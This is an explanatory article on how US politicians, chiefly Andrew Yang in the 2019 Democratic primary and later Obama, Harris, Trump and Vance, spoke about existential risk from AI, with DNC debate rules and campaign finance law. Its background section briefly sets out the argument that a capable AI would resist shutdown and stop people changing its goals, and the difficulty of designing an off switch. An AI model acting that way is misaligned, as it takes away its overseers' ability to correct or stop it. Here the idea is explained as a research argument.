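# What US politicians have said about existential risk from AI: the 2019 presidential candidates and others, and how their statements spread through media and donors

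## Background: the risk in question and the rules of the 2019 race

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades, and American politicians have spoken about it in public since at least 2016. An early example is the race for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, in which candidates campaigned mostly in 2019. They discussed AI chiefly in terms of jobs, bias and rivalry with China, but one of them, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang, said fairly clearly that it might also destroy humanity. Readers need some vocabulary from AI research to judge what he and other politicians meant. They also need to know the party's debate rules and a little campaign finance law to understand how a candidate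 few voters had heard of could reach a national audience.

### The risk

A risk is existential if the possible loss is large and permanent enough, whatever the cause. An asteroid or an engineered plague could qualify. On most readings, so could a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it. A disaster that killed millions would not qualify if societies recovered from it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of AI existential safety, describes the field's aim as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance".

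Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his book *Superintelligence*. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an official who uses the phrase after that date may mean an ordinary chatbot. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. As Burden et al. point out, a system is always aligned with somebody, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so it could be well aligned with a tyrant.

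The basic argument for the risk starts from the difficulty of stating a goal so precisely that every way of achieving it is acceptable. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which would make the most by turning the whole Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. More intelligence would not correct the mistake, because in Bostrom's view almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence (he calls this the orthogonality thesis). Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its instructions, so a capable system would have a reason to resist a shutdown. People can usually stop a machine that goes wrong, but they might fail if it plans better than they do and has anticipated the attempt.

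An off switch is the obvious reply, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to design one that works in theory. Burden et al. explain that a system will resist shutdown if its designers make shutdown worth too little to it, and that if they make it worth too much, the system gains an incentive to behave so badly that its overseers press the button. The argument's assumption that an advanced AI would relentlessly maximise a single quantity is also open to doubt, since humans are generally intelligent and don't do this. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two early writers on runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The argument does support the fairly modest conclusion that nobody should assume a very capable system will be safe. The likelihood of a catastrophe remains a matter of judgement, and two politicians could accept every step above and still differ enormously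 about it.

In 2019 the risk concerned AI systems that nobody had built. AI programs could recognise images and had beaten world champions at the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, but most did only one kind of task, and language models had only just begun to write passable paragraphs. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and work with AI has led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.

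### Five other dangers

Politicians who talk about "the risks of AI" usually have something else in mind. Five other dangers come up again and again, and an invented sentence for each may help to keep them apart:

- Job loss: "Self-driving trucks are going to put millions of drivers out of work, and Washington has no plan for them."
- Biased algorithms: "A computer program should not turn down your mortgage because of your zip code."
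- Surveillance: "The police have no business using face recognition to follow you from your house to your church."
- Autonomous weapons: "No machine should decide on its own whom to kill."
- Losing a technological race to China: "If Beijing gets the best AI before we do, Beijing will write the rules for the rest of this century."

A sentence about existential risk would be more like "We may build machines smarter than we are, lose control of them, and not survive."

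In the first three cases and the China case, people control the technology, and the harm comes from how an employer, a bank, a police department or a foreign government uses it. Autonomous weapons come closer to existential risk because they act without a person's approval, but the usual complaint is about the deaths of particular people in a particular war. A speaker can connect any of these issues with extinction, for instance by saying that an arms race will push governments to hand their arsenals to systems they do not understand. A statement about one of these issues is a warning about existential risk only if the speaker makes that connection, and listeners should not assume it.

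Concern about China needs special care because it tends to support the opposite policy. A politician who fears losing the AI race generally wants American companies to move faster, while one who fears losing control of AI has reason to want everyone to slow down, since it would matter little which country built a system that none could stop. Many politicians express both fears, sometimes in the same speech.

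Television debates leave little room for such distinctions. In the American Presidency Project's transcript of the 15 October 2019 debate, the moderator Erin Burnett raised automation only as an employment issue, citing a study according to which about a quarter of American jobs could disappear within ten years. Later that evening, Yang listed artificial intelligence among modern threats, between remarks about Russian hacking and cybersecurity, but did not say which danger he meant.

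### The word "existential" and the attributed warning

In the Democratic debates of 2019, candidates mostly used the word "existential" about climate change, so the word alone does not identify statements about AI risk. On 26 June the moderator Chuck Todd asked ten candidates to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the country, and four named climate change. "Our existential threat is climate change," said Beto O'Rourke, a former congressman from Texas, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democratic debate* (2019). Several candidates on stage the next night also called the climate crisis an existential threat, according to Fortune's live coverage (2019). Senator Kamala Harris called it an "existential threat to us as a species", in a newspaper passage preserved by News Sniffer, a website that tracks changes to news articles.

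The candidates did not always use "existential" literally. In the October debate Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of "the existential threat of climate change". Soon afterwards Senator Cory Booker complained that the candidates were ignoring a "clear and existential threat" to women's reproductive rights. Two Ohio clinics run by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care, had closed. Harris's phrase about the species fits the definition of existential risk, but Booker's plainly does not. None of these remarks concerned AI. Searching the record for "existential" would therefore turn up many remarks about climate policy and miss a politician who said simply that AI might kill everyone.

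A different ambiguity arises in an attributed warning, where the speaker reports other people's fear of AI without saying whether he or she shares it. For example, a senator might tell a town hall meeting, "I've talked to scientists who believe this technology could end the human race." That could be true even if she thinks the scientists are wrong. She would commit herself to the view if she instead said, "I believe this technology could end the human race."

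Politicians have respectable reasons to attribute warnings about AI to experts. Few politicians know much computer science, and citing people who do is an honest way to raise a technical subject. It is also safe, because a senator can say she warned of the danger if it proves real, and that she only repeated what experts told her if the public comes to find the idea ridiculous. An attributed warning is therefore decent evidence that a politician has met the idea and thinks it fit to repeat in public, but much weaker evidence that she believes it. The sentence after the warning is usually more informative. If she continues, "and that is why I want a law that lets the government halt a dangerous project," she is treating the fear as grounds for action, whatever her private estimate of the odds. If she continues, "but what keeps me up at night is your job," she is setting extinction aside. A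 headline that quoted only the warning would make the two speeches look identical.

### How candidates reached the debate stage

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, decided who could appear in the televised primary debates. Its chairman, Tom Perez, wanted small donors to have more influence than in earlier contests. A February 2019 DNC release, republished by the Nebraska Democratic Party, set out two ways to qualify for the June and July debates. A candidate could either reach 1% in three approved polls or collect donations from 65,000 people, including at least 200 in each of 20 states. If more than 20 candidates qualified, those who had met both requirements would take precedence.

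The donor threshold was based on the number of donors, regardless of how much each gave, so in principle a candidate who barely registered in the polls could get on national television with $65,000 in one-dollar donations. This favoured anyone with a devoted following online. Yang had passed the mark by 12 March, more than three months before the first debate, according to Axios' *Andrew Yang qualifies for first DNC debate with 65,000 unique donors* (2019).

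The party then made it steadily harder to qualify. For September it doubled both figures and required candidates to pass both tests (PBS, *Democrats up requirements for second round of primary debates*). Barrow's *Democratic Party ups the threshold to qualify for November debate* (2019) describes the next increase, which also let candidates qualify with a stronger showing in just two polls in the states that vote first, a concession to those campaigning hard there. By December the party required 200,000 donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic Party makes it harder to qualify for December’s presidential debate* (2019). Ballotpedia's *DNC raises polling and fundraising thresholds for January debate* (2019) gives the January figure.

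| Debate | Donors | Minimum in each of 20 states | Polling | Tests to pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2019 | 65,000 | 200 | 1% in three polls | Either | Nebraska Democratic Party |
| September and October 2019 | 130,000 | 400 | 2% in four polls | Both | PBS; Barrow |
| November 2019 | 165,000 | 600 | 3% in four polls, or 5% in two early-state polls | Both | Barrow |
| December 2019 | 200,000 | 800 | 4% in four polls, or 6% in two early-state polls | Both | Los Angeles Times |
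| January 2020 | 225,000 | 1,000 | 5% in four polls, or 7% in two early-state polls | Both | Ballotpedia |

Twenty candidates debated in the summer and ten in September. The rules were hardest on conventional politicians without a national list of supporters. Barrow reported complaints from governors who had started without one, and from senators who said they had to spend heavily on online fundraising consultants when they would rather have been meeting voters. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had already left the race, partly for this reason, and Booker's campaign manager warned that the campaign needed almost $2 million within weeks.

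Candidates who qualified for a debate had little time to speak. In October, twelve candidates shared the stage, and each had 75 seconds for an answer and 45 for a rebuttal. The moderators chose the subjects, so a candidate who wanted to discuss something else had to fit it into a reply about, for example, health care or Syria. Yang's mention of AI that night came in an answer about Vladimir Putin.

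### Gifts to candidates and super PACs

Federal law limits what one person may give to a candidate. In the 2019–20 election cycle the maximum was $2,800 per election, according to *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. The presidential primaries together counted as one election and the general election as another, so even a billionaire donor could give a candidate's campaign only $5,600, and added only one person to its donor count. The limit for 2025–26 is $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*.

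Campaigns must identify everyone who gives them more than $200 in total over the election cycle, and must ask those donors for their occupation and employer. An online platform that is itself a registered political committee must disclose every donation that passes through it, whatever its size. The public can therefore learn a lot about who funded a campaign, but the disclosures don't include donors' reasons for giving. A software engineer who gave Yang $2,800 might have feared superintelligence or liked his plan to pay every adult $1,000 a month.

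Much larger sums can go to a super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any of it to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces these groups to two 2010 court decisions. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not cap donations to committees that only do this kind of independent spending. By September 2016, super PACs had raised and spent more than $2 billion, and a handful of groups accounted for most of it. Some existed to support a single candidate and had only a few donors.

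A super PAC must report its donors to the FEC, but a donor may be another organisation, so the original source of the money can stay hidden. The spending must also be independent, which broadly means that the group and the candidate it favours may not share certain information about strategy or timing. Otherwise, donors could get around the limit on gifts to a campaign by giving to a group that took instructions from it. A 2024 FEC advisory opinion loosened this rule by letting super PACs coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates. Two watchdog organisations, the Campaign Legal Center and CREW, asked a court to strike the opinion down in May 2026 (Campaign Legal Center, *CLC, CREW Sue Federal Election Commission to Strike Down Unlawful Advisory Opinion*, 2026).

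On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling leaves existing restrictions on other coordinated spending in place, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. For example, a super PAC still may not plan its television advertising with the candidate it supports.

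## What the 2020 presidential candidates said: campaign documents and debate transcripts

Yang warned about AI before most of his rivals entered the race. In March 2018 he called it a threat to the whole species, and that December he called it a "possible existential threat". On his campaign website, he instead attributed this warning to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In the debates, he and the few rivals who mentioned AI talked about it mainly in connection with jobs and China.

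### Yang's warnings before the debates

On 26 March 2018 Yang took questions from the public on Reddit. Quartz reported that his first concern was automation, which he expected to take jobs from truck drivers, shop workers and insurance agents over the next decade, perhaps causing widespread unrest. His second was AI itself, which he called "one of the few real species/civilization-wide threats we face". He explained that he meant "AI development that runs amok".

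Yang did not attribute this view to anyone, so it counts as his own, but its meaning is less certain. The slash allows for a disaster from which civilisation would recover. "Runs amok" sounds like a loss of control, but Yang used the phrase loosely, describing the opioid epidemic in the October 2019 debate as "a disease of capitalism run amok".

In the same Reddit session, Yang reported that an AI expert had compared weaponised algorithms to "nuclear weapons, but worse", because poor countries and rogue actors could use off-the-shelf AI. The expert was warning about people using AI to cause harm, which is a different danger from AI that its own makers could not control. Yang may not have seen much difference, since either could kill a great many people, but the two dangers need different remedies. Restricting who can obtain AI would do little about the second.

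His clearest statement came nine months later, in an interview at a New York conference on work, published as MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018). The first five of the seven questions were about automation and universal basic income, Yang's plan to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The interviewer then asked which other technology issues should matter in the election. Yang chose AI, citing China, whose government he said was "essentially writing a blank check" to its AI companies. He said American companies could not match that, and that he had told them he would help as president.

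He raised the larger danger only when she asked, in her last question, whether AI needed regulation. He answered "definitely yes" and said he wanted the country's most senior technologists to advise the government so that "we don't end up doing something that threatens humanity". He added, "This is a possible existential threat", and concluded that any government therefore had a responsibility to put some sort of safeguard in place.

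Yang regularly cited technologists. In this interview he said that experts expected trucks to drive themselves within five to ten years, that "the folks in Silicon Valley" were worried about China, and that technologists he had met agreed that AI needed rules. He cited nobody for the existential threat, so that sentence is better evidence of his own opinion than it would be from a politician who rarely mentioned experts. But "possible" is a weak word that fits a probability of one in five or one in ten thousand, and he gave no number, date or account of how the disaster might happen.

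Yang also said in the interview that he wanted to avoid an AI arms race, and that this would be easier for a country that was "one of the leaders at the table" than for one far behind. He was partly right, because a country with little AI of its own has little to offer in a negotiation over limits. But he never quite resolved the problem that Chinese officials could reason the same way. Two governments that each insist on leading before they negotiate are already in an arms race, and if AI might threaten humanity, their hurry adds to the danger.

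### The campaign website and the Department of Technology

On his campaign website, Yang set out his plans for regulating AI. He wrote that automation and AI could bring unheard-of prosperity, but could also disrupt economies, "ruin lives throughout several generations" and even destroy humanity, "if experts such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are to be believed". Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, were far better known to voters than any AI researcher, which is presumably why Yang picked them.

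Yang stated the economic harms as his own view, but he attributed the warning about extinction to Hawking and Musk and made it conditional. Readers could not tell from this passage alone whether he believed them. Someone who had read the December interview would guess that he more or less did, and that he or his staff thought ordinary voters would take the idea seriously only if famous people backed it.

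The attribution matters less than it might, because Yang attached a policy to the warning. He made three promises:

- He would create a Department of Technology, based in Silicon Valley and at first focused on AI, to monitor new technology, assess its risks and issue guidance.
- He would appoint a Secretary of Technology, with a seat in the cabinet, to lead it.
- He would set up a partnership between leading technology firms and government experts to identify emerging threats and suggest ways to reduce them, while getting as much benefit as possible from innovation.

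The proposal for a cabinet department shows that he thought AI needed permanent attention from the top of government. It's a large commitment for a candidate to make if he is only repeating other people's warnings. But the department would also have assessed economic risks, so the proposal doesn't prove that he took extinction seriously.

It is less clear what the department could have done about a dangerous project. Monitoring, assessment and guidance all leave the final decision with the company, and none of the three promises included a power to license AI systems, inspect laboratories or order anyone to stop. Yang told MIT Technology Review that the secretary should be "a real technologist that other technologists admire and respect", working "close to the action". Such a person would understand the systems much better than a career politician. But the secretary would also be working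 among the people the department was supposed to watch, at companies Yang had promised to help against China, and might well come to share their view of what was safe.

In 2019 Yang also tweeted about a call with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The call suggests that Yang was curious about the subject, but it does not show that he agreed with Bostrom.

### Yang on the debate stage

On television, Yang reached a far bigger audience but had much less room to explain his views. When asked about Vladimir Putin in the debate on 15 October 2019, he listed six "21st century threats", in this order: AI, cybersecurity, climate change, loose nuclear material, military drones and non-state actors, according to the American Presidency Project transcript. He said the government was "decades behind the curve on technology", and cited the questions members of Congress had asked Mark Zuckerberg,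 the head of Facebook, as proof.

Yang gave nearly the same list five weeks later, on 20 November. In NBC News' *Read the full text from the fifth Democratic debate* (2019), the moderator Ashley Parker asked what had prepared him to respond to a terrorist attack or a major disaster, given that he had never served in government or the military. He replied that a commander-in-chief should focus on "the real threats of the 21st century". This time he listed AI second, after climate change, and left out cybersecurity.

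On both occasions, Yang called AI a threat in his own voice rather than attributing the view to Hawking or anyone else. But he did not say what the threat was, and the rest of his November answer suggests that he did not mean extinction. His next sentence was about "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", which had more data and a government that was putting billions of dollars into the technology. He then complained that in 1995 Congress had abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on scientific questions, and said this left the country 24 years behind. He also proposed a "world data organization", modelled on the World Trade Organization, as VentureBeat reported the next day. None of these ideas deals with a system that escapes human control, although an expert advisory office might have told Congress that this was conceivable.

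A supporter who remembered the 2018 interview could have heard Yang's lists as a warning about human survival, but most viewers had no reason to. He listed AI with military drones and non-state actors, which can kill many people without threatening the species, and the only explanation he gave was competition from China.

Yang had another chance to discuss AI on 19 December, when the moderator Judy Woodruff turned to China. The American Presidency Project's *Democratic Candidates Debate in Los Angeles, California* (2019) records his answer. Yang, who had family in Hong Kong, said that the authorities there had banned face masks because they were using AI to recognise protesters and detain them later. He called this "the rivalry that we have to win" and warned that China was "leapfrogging us in AI". He wanted an international coalition to set technology standards and then bring the Chinese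 to the table. An agreement on standards could conceivably make AI safer, but Yang presented it as a way to "outcompete them and win". A year earlier he had said that the goal was to avoid an arms race.

By February 2020 he was talking about economics again. In the American Presidency Project's *Democratic Candidates Debate in Manchester, New Hampshire* (2020), he responded to a question about whether a democratic socialist could lead the ticket. He said the whole argument between capitalism and socialism was out of date because the people who started it had not foreseen technology that could do "the work of thousands of humans in the blink of an eye". He used this point to argue for judging the economy by health and life expectancy instead of corporate profits.

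The short answers and crowded stage only partly explain this, because Yang had several chances to choose his own subject. The October debate ended with a question about surprising friendships, and after describing a truck driver who had supported Trump, Yang moved on to machines that he said threatened the jobs of call-centre workers, lawyers, pharmacists and radiologists. In December Woodruff invited the candidates to offer one another a gift, and Yang offered his book, about "the greatest economic transformation in our country's history". In his closing statement that night, with 60 seconds and no question to answer, he talked about elderly people who could not afford to retire, children addicted to smartphones, suicides and the wealth of Washington, but did not mention AI.

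In the televised debates, he did not repeat what he had told a technology magazine, though it would have taken only one sentence. Perhaps he thought voters would find it strange, or perhaps he worried more about lost jobs. The second explanation fits the Reddit session, where he put automation first even with a sympathetic, technically minded audience, but nothing he said in the debates rules out the first.

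### Two debates, word by word

Judging by the transcripts, AI rarely came up in the October and December debates. The twelve candidates in October said "artificial intelligence" once, and the seven in December never used that phrase but said "AI" twice. Yang made all three mentions.

The candidates said "existential" five times in the two debates. Sanders used the word three times and Senator Amy Klobuchar once, all about climate change. Booker used it once, about the closure of clinics in Ohio. In December, when Sanders was asked about the lack of black candidates on stage, he went back to climate change, "the existential issue", and the moderator Amna Nawaz asked him to address race.

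The word "automation" was much more common in the October debate. It came up nine times, six of them in questions from Erin Burnett, and always in relation to work. No moderator in either debate asked about any other aspect of AI, so the low count is partly a result of what journalists asked. If one of them had asked whether AI might endanger humanity, each candidate would have had to respond, and the transcripts would be much more informative.

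Counts like these have other weaknesses. They miss anyone who discusses the subject in different words, as Mayor Pete Buttigieg probably did in December when he accused China of "the use of technology for the perfection of dictatorship". They can also include unrelated remarks. In November, a little before Yang spoke of an arms race in AI, Representative Tulsi Gabbard promised to end a "new cold war and arms race", but she was talking about foreign policy in general. The counts also cover only candidates who qualified for the debates. Marianne Williamson, Bill de Blasio, Michael Bloomberg and the Republicans who challenged Trump took part in neither debate, so the counts are no evidence about them.

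A transcript is most useful for showing a candidate's wording, the order in which they raised topics, and the question they were answering. Even the wording can be slightly wrong. In the NBC News transcript, Senator Elizabeth Warren exempts the first $50 billion of a fortune from her wealth tax, but the figure in her plan and in the other debates was $50 million. Either she misspoke or the transcriber misheard.

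It is harder to know what candidates believed or understood. Candidates repeat lines that have gone over well, and sometimes adjust them. Yang told MIT Technology Review that 5 million Americans worked at the truck stops, motels and diners that served truckers, and ten months later he told the October audience it was 7 million. We can't tell from either number how carefully he had studied the matter. Similarly, a candidate who lists AI as a threat may have read about it in depth or may have just picked up the phrase from an adviser.

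### The argument about jobs

The candidates came closest to debating AI in the October debate, when they disagreed about automation. Burnett first asked Sanders, who wanted the federal government to guarantee everyone a job, whether he was promising work for every person replaced by a machine. "Damn right we will," he answered. He said that rebuilding roads, water systems and airports could employ 15 million people, that his climate plan would create up to 20 million jobs, and that the country needed more teachers, doctors, carpenters and childcare workers.

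Yang objected that most Americans did not want to work for the federal government, and asked who would manage them and what would happen to people who were bad at their assigned jobs. He said a jobs guarantee would also do nothing for people like his wife, who was at home with their two sons, one of them autistic, while a payment of $1,000 a month would reach her. Booker later answered that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would put more money in workers' pockets than Yang's plan.

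Warren had written that blaming automation for lost jobs was "a good story, except it's not really true". When Burnett challenged her on this, she said the main cause was "bad trade policy", made to suit multinational corporations with no loyalty to American workers. She proposed strengthening unions and letting employees elect 40% of the directors of very large companies, which she said would make boards more reluctant to move factories to Mexico. Yang replied that people could see self-service kiosks in every McDonald's, that truck driving was the most common job in 29 states, and that his friends in California were already testing self-driving trucks.

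Warren and Yang were partly addressing different questions, so both could have been right. Warren was explaining past factory closures, and Yang was mostly predicting what would happen to drivers and shop workers. Warren did not say what she expected of future machines, and her next answer was about raising Social Security payments by $200 a month. She added that she wanted "to understand the data on this".

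The other candidates fell between the two. Julián Castro, a former housing secretary, thought automation was part of the problem and was willing to test a basic income on a small scale. Gabbard called the fear of automation "well founded" and supported a basic income, but she also blamed bad trade deals. Joe Biden, in an answer about taxing the rich, agreed that "the fourth industrial revolution is costing jobs", but he also blamed corporate greed. Yang constantly used the phrase "the fourth industrial revolution" for the spread of automation and AI.

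Nobody in this exchange suggested that machines able to replace millions of workers might also be dangerous in other ways. The two ideas are connected, since AI that could do most human jobs would be getting close to artificial general intelligence. Yang held both views and was the obvious person to link them, but he talked only about trucks.

Later in the evening the moderators asked about the power of large technology companies, and again nobody mentioned AI. Warren wanted to break up Amazon and other giants, while Senator Kamala Harris pressed her to join a call for Twitter to suspend Trump's account. O'Rourke wanted to regulate social media companies as publishers. Yang said that breaking up the companies would not make children healthier, citing studies that linked smartphones to anxiety and depression. He also said that people should own their data and share in the profits from it,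 but he did not bring up his proposed Department of Technology.

### Military rivalry, policing and bias

Buttigieg was the other candidate who made AI a theme, and he focused on military power. According to VentureBeat, he complained in the November debate that the United States was giving AI research a fraction of the attention and resources that China was. He said that if the country fell behind, its most expensive new ships "just turned into bigger targets". In June, he had argued that Trump should worry less about a trade war and more about whether China would overtake America in AI.

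Buttigieg, a former naval intelligence officer, warned in his own words, and quite specifically, that cheap, smart weapons might make large warships vulnerable. This was a reasonable concern, but he worried that America would have too little AI. His view matched official opinion. Earlier that month the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, had delivered a draft report that mentioned China more than 50 times and concluded that China was outspending the United States.

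Democratic candidates criticised Trump for having no proper AI strategy, though in February 2019 he had signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It told federal agencies to prioritise AI research and make more government data available to researchers. As its title suggests, the order addressed the danger of America losing its lead. That summer, as VentureBeat noted, the White House revised its research plan to call for more cooperation with business and allied countries. Trump and his Democratic critics agreed that America should race for the lead in AI but disagreed about how much to spend.

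John Delaney, a former congressman from Maryland, had the longest record on AI. He had co-founded the House AI Caucus in 2017, and he ran with a full national AI strategy. He was an optimist who saw AI chiefly as an opportunity that the country might waste by failing to plan. His example suggests that politicians who know more about AI are not necessarily more frightened of it.

Sanders and Booker had firm proposals about systems already in use. In August 2019 Sanders published a criminal justice plan that included a ban on facial recognition in policing. Booker had joined other Democrats that April in introducing a bill to make large companies check their automated decision systems for bias. Both men were responding to harms that had already happened, such as a false match by a police computer or a loan refused for no good reason. They may have been more exact than Yang was about the risk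 to humanity because it is much easier to draft a rule against a particular use of an existing program than against a machine that nobody has built.

The table compares the candidates' positions. It lists a danger under a candidate's name only if the candidate raised it or accepted it in reply to a question.

| Candidate | Danger named | Setting | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | AI that "runs amok", a threat to the species (own view) | Reddit session, March 2018 | None specific to AI in Quartz's report |
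| Yang | "Possible existential threat" (own view) | Magazine interview, December 2018 | Department of Technology |
| Yang | Destruction of humanity (attributed to Hawking and Musk) | Campaign website | Department of Technology; partnership with technology firms |
| Yang | Losing the AI race to China | Debates, November and December 2019 | World data organisation; coalition on technology standards |
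| Yang | Job loss | Debate, October 2019 | $1,000 a month for every adult |
| Buttigieg | Military weakness against China | Debate, November 2019 | More attention and resources for AI research |
| Sanders | Job loss | Debate, October 2019 | Federal jobs guarantee |
| Sanders | Police use of facial recognition | Criminal justice plan, August 2019 | Ban |
| Warren | Trade policy and corporate power, not automation | Debate, October 2019 | Employee-elected directors; stronger unions |
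| Castro | Job loss, as part of a wider problem | Debate, October 2019 | Trial of a basic income; public investment |
| Gabbard | Job loss and insecurity | Debate, October 2019 | Basic income |
| Biden | Job loss | Debate, October 2019 | None specific to automation |
| Booker | Biased algorithms | Senate bill, April 2019 | Compulsory checks by large companies |
| Delaney | Wasted opportunity more than danger | Campaign platform | National AI strategy |
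| Trump | Loss of American leadership | Executive order, February 2019 | Priority for AI research in federal agencies |

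## What presidents, vice presidents and other White House hopefuls said: speeches and interviews, 2016 to 2026

Barack Obama talked about machines taking over the world roughly a year and a half before Yang did, and was not very worried. Ten years later President Trump called the idea a hoax, while several Democrats who hoped to succeed him said that AI threatened humanity. Most of these statements come from speeches, interviews and social media posts, where politicians could choose their words and had more time than the 75 seconds allowed for a debate answer.

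### Obama's "yet"

In an interview Wired published in October 2016, Obama distinguished specialised AI, which does one job, from general AI, which he thought was a long way off. He had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over, and to worry more about hostile actors breaking into computer systems. But he could imagine a specialised program causing a disaster, such as a self-teaching algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. Joi Ito, who ran the MIT Media Lab and took part in the interview, said that general AI would need a dozen or more breakthroughs, and Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

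By saying "yet", Obama made a claim about timing, and he never said that machines could not take over. In a report that same month, the White House advised that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation was to fix the security, privacy and safety problems AI already had. This advice is sensible if general AI arrives slowly and resembles earlier systems, because engineers and officials can learn as they go, but it is much weaker if progress is fast. In joking about the power cord, Obama also left out the trouble researchers have had designing a reliable off switch. Hillary Clinton, who was running to succeed him, wrote about the subject in a memoir after she lost.

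### Harris in London

In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris led the American delegation to the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, and gave a speech in London. She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said could endanger the existence of humanity. She then turned to harms that had already happened and that she said also felt existential to the people affected. Her examples included an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs.

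According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024), Harris was broadening the word "existential" beyond human extinction and similar scenarios. She did so by applying it to threats to one person's existence as well as humanity's. The old man may die without his medicine, and for him that loss would be as total and permanent as any. But by that test a drunk driver is also an existential risk, and the word no longer distinguishes dangers that a society survives from those it doesn't.

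There is a respectable argument for Harris's broader use of "existential". The victims of present harms are real, a distant catastrophe is uncertain, and a government that cannot stop a faulty algorithm from cancelling someone's insurance is unlikely to manage a superintelligence. Harris could have made that argument without redefining the word, by saying that both kinds of harm deserved attention. Presumably she wanted the urgency it carries. But a government can now say it is tackling existential risk when it has only restricted fake photographs, and listeners cannot easily tell the difference. In 2019 Harris had used the word strictly, when she called climate change a threat "to us as a species".

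She accepted that AI could endanger humanity and put that danger first. But both causes she gave involved people using AI as a weapon, and she did not describe a system escaping its makers' control.

President Biden said less about the risk. When reporters asked him in April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be. That September he told the United Nations that people had to govern the technology and not let it govern them. A Hollywood film reportedly added to his concern.

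### The 2024 race

In 2023 a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk predicted that some candidate would almost certainly take up AI in the 2024 presidential election, and that it might become a central issue. The prediction was reasonable, because ChatGPT had made AI famous within months, and hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

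Will Hurd, a Republican former congressman and CIA officer who had sat on OpenAI's board, fitted the prediction best. He compared AI to nuclear fission, which produces electricity when controlled and an explosion when not. Hurd never qualified for a debate and left the race in October 2023. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ran first as a Democrat and then as an independent, also spoke about AI, but voters knew him mainly for his views on vaccines. He stopped campaigning in August 2024 and endorsed Trump. The Washington Examiner found several other candidates' positions unclear. In the first Republican debate, Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, mocked a rival for sounding like ChatGPT.

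Trump made the gloomier remarks of the two main candidates. Scientific American reported that he told Fox Business early in 2024 that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because it had no "real solution". His example was a fake video in which he appeared to advertise a product, not human extinction. He came closer to discussing existential risk in June, on the podcaster Logan Paul's show, where he agreed that AI was alarming. When the conversation reached superintelligence, he said that some people thought it would take over the human race, and added that they would see how it all worked out. He also said that America had to be ahead of China.

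His running mate, J. D. Vance, said that "one of the biggest" risks was the "insane political bias" of chatbots against conservatives. Scientific American said this claim was overblown, citing several studies in which most language models gave centrist or moderately left-leaning answers to political questions.

When Harris debated Trump on 10 September 2024, she became the first candidate to mention AI in a general-election presidential debate. She said America should invest in its own technology "so that we win the race on AI". She did not repeat her London warning to the debate audience, which was many times larger. GZERO Media counted three mentions of AI in her party's platform. They concerned research and jobs, military technology, and the need for rules to keep up with innovation.

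The prediction was wrong for 2024. Candidates talked about AI, but nobody with a chance of winning made it a main theme, and the two nominees mostly discussed it in terms of leadership, bias, fraud and fake images. The prediction looks better for 2028. Another participant in the same discussion had replied that even a candidate's central promises might never become policy.

### Vance and the "trojan horse"

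In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, gave his first major speech abroad at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the four priorities Vance set out: keeping America in the lead, resisting excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological censorship, and making sure American workers benefited. He also said AI would "never replace human beings", but he was talking about work, where he expected it to make people more productive, as earlier machines had.

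The dangers Vance warned of in this speech were regulators, censors and rival countries. A few months later, he told an interviewer that he had read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI escapes human control.

He had also told the Paris audience that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. He repeated the concern in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for government oversight. In a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse".

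Vance's suspicion has a sound basis. Rules cost money to follow, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can afford this more easily than a start-up with three engineers, so an established company may welcome rules that burden its competitors more. Stokel-Walker describes Vance as a populist who distrusts large companies, even as he argues for leaving them fairly free. Vance can hold both positions by arguing that regulation favors large companies.

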